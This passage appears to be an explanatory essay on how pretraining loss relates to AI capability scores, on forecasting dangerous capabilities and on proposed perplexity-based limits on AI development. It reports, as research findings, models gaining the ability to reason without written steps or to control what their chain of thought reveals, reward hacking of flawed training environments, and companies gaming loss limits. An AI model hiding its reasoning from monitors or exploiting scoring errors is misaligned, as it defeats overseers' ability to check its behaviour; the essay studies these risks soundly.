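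GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI, so ranking the two by loss in early 2025 would have put the weaker model first. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5 because neither model had reasoning training, whereas o3 did. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its AECI is 10 points higher, so lower loss did go with greater ability in that comparison.

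Anthropic released its three Sonnet models over eight months. Their losses were the same to three decimal places, but AECI rose by 10.5 points, mostly between the second and third models.

### Closer agreement in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 models fit together much better.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
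| August internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| September internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of these seven models, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. The August model also has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which scores 3.6 points more. Loss was a good guide to the order of these models' scores, but a difference of three or four points could still come from something other than loss.

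Dividing the rise in AECI by the fall in loss gives the number of index points for each 0.01 nats.

| From | To | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI | Points per 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 10.5 | Undefined |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Fable 5 | 0.029 | 29.4 | 10.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.013 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November internal model | 0.012 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

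A forecaster using the rate of 10.1 would have expected the November model to score about 12 points higher than Fable 5.2, but it scored 6.9 points higher.

The falling rate may partly reflect differences in post-training rather than a smaller gain from each further reduction in loss. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 took more than 15 months, so it includes more than a year of better post-training. Ivanov estimates that the index rises 6.9 points a year at equal loss. Subtracting that gain for the time between models lowers the rate for this step from 10.1 to about 7.1. For the five months from Fable 5 to the November internal model, the rate drops only from 6.6 to about 5.4. This rough correction removes about half of the difference between the two rates, though Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models such as Claude.

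The rates are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 extends about three points either side of its score. If the gain of 6.9 points were off by three, the last rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8. Over smaller steps, the rates are close to meaningless. The rate was 23.5 points per 0.01 nats between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 3.3 between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. In the first of these steps the loss fell by only 0.002, and rounding alone could put the true fall anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003.

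The same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability, even within one company and one year. The gain also depends on how much post-training improved over the same period, which the loss curve does not measure.

### OpenAI's loss starts falling faster

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's curve for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the curve, leaving out the unreleased model, and the lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before that date and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 nats in the nine months to November 2026, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

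The size of the speed-up is uncertain because a fit like this estimates two slopes, a starting level and a break date from about a dozen points. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates it at four to ten times, depending on the fit.

Part of the early fall may also have been a return to a level OpenAI had already reached. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-4.5 came out 14 months earlier. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and the models OpenAI released after it had higher losses. A chart of releases therefore reflects OpenAI's decisions about size and cost as well as its skill at pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these causes. For Anthropic at least, compute is probably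 not the main cause of the fall in loss. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

The capability index sped up much less than the loss. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's main models gained 10.6 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, then 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 13 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch scored GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly level at 174. The gain from GPT-5.2 to that score is about 22 points a year, which is twice the earlier rate but far short of a sevenfold increase. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at the corresponding time in either ECI or METR's own index, the MCI. METR uses the MCI alongside other tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

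Growth in the index sped up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score began to rise 90% faster, and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

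dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a single jump at the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fitted quite well. There are too few points to tell which account is right, but on either one, the index began to rise faster at a time that doesn't match the break in OpenAI's loss.

METR proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a December 5 research note, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many output tokens to solve a problem. Models can write as much as they need on ECI and MCI, so a score can rise through better use of tokens while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. If progress came mainly from using more tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining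 in 2026, the index could have risen fairly steadily throughout.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports. It fits well with an OpenAI finding, reported by 机器之心, that the range of tasks OpenAI's models can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls. If METR is right, an index that allowed no written reasoning should follow the loss curve much more closely than ECI does. That index should have changed little between GPT-4o and o3, then risen faster in 2026.

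Anthropic's curve is less dramatic. METR thinks that its loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling before then. The reported figures support this caution. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell by 0.029, or about 0.025 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model it fell by 0.025, or about 0.043 a year, which is less than twice as fast. (These averages could hide a steeper stretch just before Mythos Preview.)

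Even this may overstate the change, because the chart plots released models at their release dates but internal models before any release. The August internal model already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. Adding internal models only at the end of a curve makes the recent slope look steeper than it is.

### Doubts about the measurements

Outsiders cannot repeat either company's measurement because the code is private. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI describes its held-out sample as small. A small sample can still show the main trend, because all the models predict the same code. Suppose, as in the earlier example about drug interactions, that the difference between two models' penalties varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If the tokens were independent, 3,600 of them would be enough for an average difference of 0.01 nats to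 reach twice its standard error. The gap of 0.002 nats between o1 and o3 would need 90,000. Tokens in one file are far from independent, so more would be needed in practice, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 0.1 nats across several models. A small sample from one company's codebase may still be unrepresentative, even of other code.

The possible tokenizer error could have a larger effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer. GPT-4o used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary and so tends to need fewer tokens for the same text. If OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this, GPT-4o's loss per token looks too high compared with GPT-4's. With 5% fewer tokens, for example, a loss of 0.859 would become 0.904 with no change in how well the model predicts the code. That difference of 0.045 equals about two years of progress at the old rate. Correcting for it over the roughly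 three years before the break would raise the old rate from 0.022 to about 0.037 and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to about fourfold. The break would remain, because the tokenizer changed long before 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. A related criticism is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because among 19 downloadable models, losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, and using any of the three gave much the same result. But each of the three combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets didn't always correlate as well. OpenAI's test uses a single codebase, so it is more like an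 individual dataset than a mix. None of the 19 models came from OpenAI either, so the concern remains open.

For the index scores, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the public one. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 is therefore not good evidence that it is weaker than Fable 5.2. The mismatches above are less exposed to this bias because they all come from comparisons within one company.

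How fast models appear to improve depends on how Epoch's scale is spaced. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the size of a point elsewhere depends on the S-shaped curves it assumes for each test. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares this to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If someone doubled every distance above 150, so that 155 became 160 and 160 became 170, the test results and the order of the models would stay the same, but OpenAI's progress after GPT-5 would look twice as fast.

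AECI and Epoch's ECI already differ in this way at the top of the scale. They almost agree on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI and scored 162.5 on ECI in September 2026. The gain between the two models is therefore 10.1 points per 0.01 nats on AECI and 7.1 on ECI.

Loss is no better as a measure of ability. The same forum post likens it to reaction time, which doesn't rise or fall in proportion to intelligence. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty. If the minimum were 0.6 nats for OpenAI's code, a fall of 0.01 nats would remove 3% of the loss above that minimum at GPT-4o's level and 6% at GPT-6.2 Astra's.

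These doubts weaken claims about how fast loss or capability is changing much more than claims about which model ranks higher. GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a lower capability score than o3, and stretching either scale can't change those rankings. The difference in scores is too large to be noise, since Epoch's 90% intervals are 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3.

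## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from a loss curve

Pachocki also used OpenAI's curve to predict future capabilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Someone worried about hacking or biological weapons needs a more specific forecast. They have to estimate first what the loss will be on some future date, then what a model with that loss will be able to do, and finally how much harm people could do with that ability.

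### Loss, ability and harm

Future loss is the easiest of these to estimate if the forecaster knows how the developer will train the model. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of their larger models to within 0.7%, which would be an error of about 0.005 nats at GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761. But they had planned those training runs themselves. To predict the loss two years from now, a forecaster also has to guess how much computing power developers will buy and what they will discover in the meantime.

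Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but general strength is easier to predict than any particular ability. Even among well-known tests, only 39% improved smoothly enough with loss to fit a simple trend. Dangerous abilities are probably harder to predict than average, because they often require many steps, smaller models may not have them at all, and few have a large test with answers that anyone can check.

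The loss doesn't help estimate harm, which depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, and how far they could get without the model. Harm also depends on the defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their software. Errors in these estimates multiply, so if a forecaster knows the number of attempts, the increase in the success rate, and the damage per success each only to within a factor of three, the estimate of total harm could be 27 times too high or too low.

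Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that some model reaches a loss of 0.70 within a year, a 30% chance that such a model could guide a novice through making a certain weapon, and a 5% chance that someone would then cause a disaster with it. Multiplying the three gives 1.35%. If the second estimate were 20%, the result would be 0.9%. Few people could defend choosing 30% over 20%, yet that choice can affect whether precautions seem justified.

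### From a loss to a date

Suppose the forecaster has somehow worked out that an ability appears at a loss of 0.70 nats, give or take 0.03. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall the rest of the way at the two rates Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's curve, one for the period before February 2026 and one for the period after.

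| | At 0.022 nats a year | At 0.156 nats a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 0.73 | 1 month | 5 days |
| Time to reach 0.70 | 1.5 years | 2.5 months |
| Time to reach 0.67 | 2.8 years | 5 months |
| Uncertainty in the date from 0.03 nats | 1.4 years either way | 0.2 years either way |

A faster fall makes the date more precise, because the loss crosses the uncertain range more quickly, but it also leaves less time to act. A developer that needs six months to prepare its safeguards would have to start when the loss was 0.011 nats above the critical level at the old rate, and 0.078 nats above it at the new one.

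The forecaster also has to decide which rate will continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden drop came from OpenAI working through a backlog and then applying a better method to computing power it already had. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw isn't certain of this simple explanation, but considers it the one that others have to beat.

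A backlog can be cleared only once, so a forecaster who accepted this explanation wouldn't extrapolate the rate of 0.156 for long. The average rate from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 0.057 nats a year, might be a better guide. At that rate the loss would reach 0.70 in about seven months. But Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. A forecaster can't settle this disagreement from the curve, because one burst looks much the same whether or not another will follow.

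### Progress that leaves the loss unchanged

These dates assume that an ability always appears at the same loss, but post-training breaks that assumption. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all its progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecast based only on loss would have predicted very little of that progress.

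Ivanov estimates that AECI scores rise 6.9 points a year at equal loss, which allows a rough correction to forecasts based on a loss curve. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on AECI. If that ratio holds in general, 6.9 points correspond to about 0.019 nats. Each year of better post-training would therefore raise the loss at which a given ability appears by about 0.019 nats, while pretraining lowers the actual loss.

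At the old rate of 0.022 nats a year, this correction almost halves the wait for an ability 0.03 nats away, from 16 months to about 9. Ivanov's 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0 points a year gives a range of roughly 8 to 10 months. At the new rate, the correction only shortens the wait from ten weeks to nine. However, the exchange rate comes from a single pair of models, and Ivanov's trend comes only from downloadable models.

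Post-training also improves in jumps, which an average rate hides. At the same exchange rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.06 nats, which would take 2.8 years at the old rate. A forecaster who relied on loss alone when GPT-4o came out in May 2024 would have expected a model as capable as o3 in early 2027, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

Abilities also don't all speed up at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, improved along a single straight line. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work. Hacking is better suited to reinforcement learning,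 because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Advice on growing a virus is much harder to check automatically, so post-training may add more uncertainty to forecasts of hacking ability than to forecasts of biological ability.

### How likely a danger must be before one acts

None of this uncertainty is a reason to wait for a better forecast. Suppose an unnecessary precaution costs $1 million and missing a real danger costs $99 million. As with any yes-or-no decision, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs:

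1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01

Precautions are therefore worth taking when the probability of danger is above 1%. At 2%, the average cost is $0.98 million with precautions and $1.98 million without them.

A policy like this produces mostly false alarms. Among dangers with a probability of just over 1%, about 99 in 100 never occur, and taking the precaution each time is still correct. This is hard to sustain, because people who have sat through thirty false alarms tend to conclude that the forecaster is unreliable. The 99-to-1 ratio also applies only to a particular precaution. Delaying a release for a year costs far more than running one more test, so the test is worthwhile at a much lower probability.

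In the earlier example, the forecasts of 1.35% and 0.9% fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but mistaking one for the other would cost little. If the true figure is 1.35%, skipping the precaution loses an average of $0.35 million. If the forecast is 0.9% but the true figure is 10%, the average loss is $9 million. So a forecaster with limited time should look for reasons why the danger might be much more likely than it seems, instead of refining an estimate that is already close to the threshold.

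When the threshold is low, greater uncertainty about the loss at which an ability will appear also means that precautions should begin earlier. Suppose the best guess is still 0.70, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. Someone with a threshold of 50% would act when the loss reached 0.70, but someone with a threshold of 1% would have to act at 0.77, since there is a 1% chance that the ability appears at that loss or higher. That is more than three years earlier at the old rate of decline and five months earlier at the new one. If the standard deviation were 0.06, the person with the 1% threshold would have to act at 0.84.

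The figure of 0.77 depends on the tail of the bell curve, where there is the least evidence for the curve's shape. A curve with the same centre and scale but thicker tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) would put the time to act at about 0.84. Part of this argument therefore rests on judgment, however precise the loss measurements are.

Forecasts of danger should be scored by a rule that gives a lot of weight to low probability thresholds. The log score does this, but pretraining loss applies it to next-token predictions, not to forecasts of danger. A model could predict tokens very well while its developer forecast its capabilities very badly, and the loss would not reflect the bad forecasts.

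Scoring danger forecasts directly is possible but slow. Suppose each danger of some kind has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.2%. Anyone who relied on the second forecaster and planned to act at 1% would underestimate how close they were to having to act. Yet the second forecaster's expected log score is worse by only 0.008 nats per question, and it would take about 1,600 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Nobody has close to that many resolved questions about dangerous capabilities, so people have to judge forecasters on more common events, such as scores on hacking tests, and hope that skill at forecasting those carries over to forecasting dangers.

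### How long a model can pass for human

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI made a well-known attempt to interpret a loss figure directly, without fitting a curve to test scores. They asked how much text a reader would need to tell a model's writing from a person's.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that both the model and human writers give to every token. The judge starts with even odds that a passage is human. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the true probability of that token divided by the model's. If a human did write the passage, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the excess loss per token. Getting from even odds to 9 to 1 requires a rise of ln 9, or 2.2 nats, so

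tokens needed ≈ 2.2 ÷ excess loss per token

Real people are much worse at this than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu used a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. The last column below assumes a factor of 20, chosen only for illustration.

| Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a human judge |
|---|---|---|
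| 0.07 | 31 | 630 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 2,200 | 44,000 |

If experts can't distinguish a model's full-length scientific papers from real ones, the model can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into writing one. A scaling law gives the computing power needed to reach the excess loss this requires. Barnett and Besiroglu treated that figure as an upper limit on the computing power needed to do the work, because a model might well be able to do it without passing for human.

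The method is appealing because it needs no test scores, so forecasters can apply it to abilities that no model has yet. But its answer is extremely sensitive to the scaling law. With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.154, so convincing a judge over ten times as much text takes about 3 million times the compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and other Epoch researchers refitted the same data and got exponents that imply about 400,000 times. They also raised the estimated entropy of the text from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token. For a model with a loss of 1.90, that change alone reduces the excess loss from 0.21 to 0.08 and raises the number of tokens an ideal judge needs to read from about 10 to 27.

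Passing for human may also be the wrong standard. A model clearly doesn't need to meet it to do useful work. Models wrote useful programs when their excess loss was still large enough for an ideal judge to distinguish their output from human text within a few lines, and developers deliberately use post-training to make models' writing less like ordinary human text.

Passing for human may not be sufficient either. A scientific paper reports measurements that nobody could have predicted with certainty, and that unpredictability is part of the text's entropy. A model that invented a measurement by sampling from the right probabilities would pass every test the ideal judge could apply, but the paper would be worthless because the model hadn't done the experiment. Passing for human shows that a model can write what scientists write, given what they knew before the experiment.

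The biggest problem with using this method to forecast dangerous capabilities is that it gives an upper limit on compute. That limit indicates the latest point at which an ability should arrive, but someone with a threshold of 1% needs to know the earliest. The method also shares the weakness of any average over text, since a skill that matters for one token in 100,000 has almost no effect on how long a judge has to read.

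### Forecasts that start from the ability

Other methods start with the ability itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) look for signs of an ability in models still too weak to show it. When they fine-tuned small models on examples of a task, the models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than they would have without fine-tuning. With more examples, this happened at an even higher loss.

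Suppose models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples begin to improve at a loss of 2.3, and models fine-tuned on 500 begin at 2.2. If each tenfold cut in examples lowers the point by another 0.1, then a model that sees only five examples in its prompt should begin at 2.0. The forecaster can work this out before any model has reached 2.0. (These numbers are invented, and the real fits use a more flexible curve.)

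Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where the answer was already known, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than chance. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that is a year's warning, which is much better than having only chance-level scores. But the method predicts when improvement will begin, not how good the model will become, and it needs training examples of the task. Collecting thousands of worked examples of weapon design to fine-tune a model on them would create some of the danger being forecast.

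Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores without using pretraining loss in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six forecasting methods by testing each on the past results of 38 models. They then used a two-step method to forecast how well AI agents would do on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. This method first predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer) from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating.

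In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of about six points over most of a year is good by the standards of this field. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low rather than too high, because their method didn't account for models using more computing power on each answer. This is only one data point, on a test where the best agents were already doing well. Hacking a defended network has no fixed list of problems to score, and even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score doesn't establish how much harm a model could do.

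A model that already exists raises a different forecasting problem. It may refuse every dangerous request in a test with a thousand prompts, then comply with one of the billions it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model gives the harmful response, even when p is too small for the response to appear in testing. They then study the largest values of p using extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

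The paper's main finding is that −ln p falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts, where p is the probability of a harmful response to the most dangerous prompt. For example, suppose −ln p is 10 for the worst of 1,000 prompts and 8 for the worst of 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by 0.8, which gives 5.1 for the worst of a million. This means p rises from about 1 in 22,000 with 1,000 prompts to about 1 in 170 with a million.

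When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is often accurate enough to decide whether a safeguard needs more work, because dangers this rare can differ by factors of thousands. The quantity they extrapolate, −ln p, is the model's loss on a harmful response, so they are still forecasting from loss, but not from loss on general text. The forecast applies only to the model they tested, and it assumes that people's requests after release resemble the test prompts. That assumption fails when an attacker keeps adjusting a request until it works.

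The three methods serve different purposes, and a careful developer would use all of them. Fine-tuning, the only one that uses general pretraining loss, gives early warning of an ability that no current model shows. Benchmark trends help forecast timing once agents have begun to succeed, and rare-behaviour forecasts apply shortly before release.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Loss has tracked one ability that matters for safety, which is reasoning without written steps. Developers monitor the written thinking of reasoning models for signs of bad intentions, and this monitoring can catch less when a model can work out more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for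 chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation.

Loss should work here, though it fails elsewhere, because it is measured under nearly the same conditions as the ability. In pretraining, a model has to predict each token immediately, without first writing out intermediate steps. If the next token is the answer to a calculation, the model has to do the calculation internally to predict it well. Long chains of actions and tool use, which usually weaken the link between loss and ability, are mostly absent.

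However, OpenAI found that some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning, so loss doesn't fully explain it. draganover gives the example of a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so does more computation before each token. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning reveals. A model could therefore become harder to monitor without any fall in loss. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

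When OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz). The remark is slightly unfair to outsiders, who had never seen the loss values and could hardly have made such a prediction. But OpenAI's own researchers had those values for years, and they have published no forecast from before 2026 that a model with a loss of 0.76 would produce new mathematics.

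The finding about unwritten reasoning doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the researchers found the pattern after training the models. Pachocki's loss window of 0.68 to 0.70, at least as overfeed.news reports it, doesn't refute him either. It doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it.

Unwritten reasoning would be a good capability on which to properly test forecasts from loss. draganover wants every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has done, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. A developer could then use that relationship and a forecast of the next model's loss to predict the length of task that model will be able to complete in this way, and anyone could check the prediction when the model is finished.

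## Using loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve to support a proposal to slow AI development. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he suggests that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

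He doesn't say where the first limit should be, but he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in his window of 0.68 to 0.70 by the time anyone first uses them.

Eight days later, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took up the idea in an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports the essay's two principles: limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real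 competitive cost". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Why loss rather than benchmarks or computing power

According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do once models answer nearly every question correctly. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

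The biggest advantage of a limit on loss is probably that it could stop a training run before it starts, since researchers have predicted the loss of a planned run to within 1%. A capability score is available only once the model exists, when its developer may already be using it.

Existing laws mostly use computing power instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assumed more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as developers were turning to reasoning. Pretraining has since sped up again, but the threshold can now miss models that advance the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, many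 of them far less, and that some of these models had pushed the frontier of capability.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, a law based only on training compute could miss much of a leading developer's work. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so fast that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run.

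Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year (an invented rate). A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need less than 10²⁵ in just over two years, and the law would be out of date again. A limit on loss wouldn't need this kind of adjustment, because better pretraining methods lower the loss. Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

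### One limit for several companies

A single loss limit for all companies requires a common way of measuring loss, which the published curves don't provide. If the limit were a loss of 0.70 nats per token, measured on each company's own code, Claude 1 would have passed it in March 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra still wouldn't have reached it.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for testing every company's models. Measuring loss in bits per byte would account for the different tokenizers, but not for differences in training text, which can give two equally capable models different losses. A company whose training text happened to resemble the shared dataset would reach the limit sooner than a rival with equally good models.

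Mowshowitz doesn't mind if companies' published figures can't be compared with each other at first, since the trend within each family of models matters most. A limit could likewise allow each company to go only a set amount below its own best loss. But that would tend to preserve the companies' current order, so those behind would have little reason to accept it.

### Gains that a limit on loss would miss

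Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. In his example, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

Pachocki had listed this problem himself, and his proposal refers to "other measurements" as well as perplexity. Larsen and colleagues reply that the objection shows only that a limit on loss is incomplete, so developers should add other limits. A limit on pretraining may also eventually limit the gains from reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. If language models work the same way, there is a limit to how much reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model.

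Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter AI despite the limit on perplexity. If they are right, a limit on loss alone would do little to delay AI improving itself without human control, the development that worries both companies most.

Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, because companies that had agreed to one standard could extend it. A company might instead cite its compliance with the loss limit as a reason to refuse stricter ones. Larsen and colleagues expect the benefit to outweigh this risk, but that is a guess about politics and depends little on how models learn.

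### Making the number look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a limit on loss would be easy to evade. A company close to the limit would want a worse score, meaning a higher loss, and some training choices raise the measured loss without weakening the model that comes out of post-training. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it costs the company almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

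Even a small distortion of the measured loss would help a company delay reaching the limit. Adding 0.02 nats would gain it about seven weeks at the rate OpenAI's curve has recently fallen, or 11 months at the rate before 2026.

Auditing is the best response to the risk that companies will evade a loss limit. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technically skilled auditors could read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to check whether the company had hidden some of the model's ability. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses, and developers could then amend the standard.

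Deciding what counts as abuse is harder. Companies change their training methods all the time, often for good reasons. In the experiments on weight decay, the setting with the lowest loss usually didn't produce the best model after fine-tuning, so a developer with a higher loss may simply be making a better product. Auditors could avoid judging motives by applying the limit to the lowest loss they can reach with a standard amount of extra training. That would make cheating less rewarding, but auditors would need the model's weights and considerable computing power, and the limit would lose much of the simplicity of using a single number.

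### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. 凤凰网科技 reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

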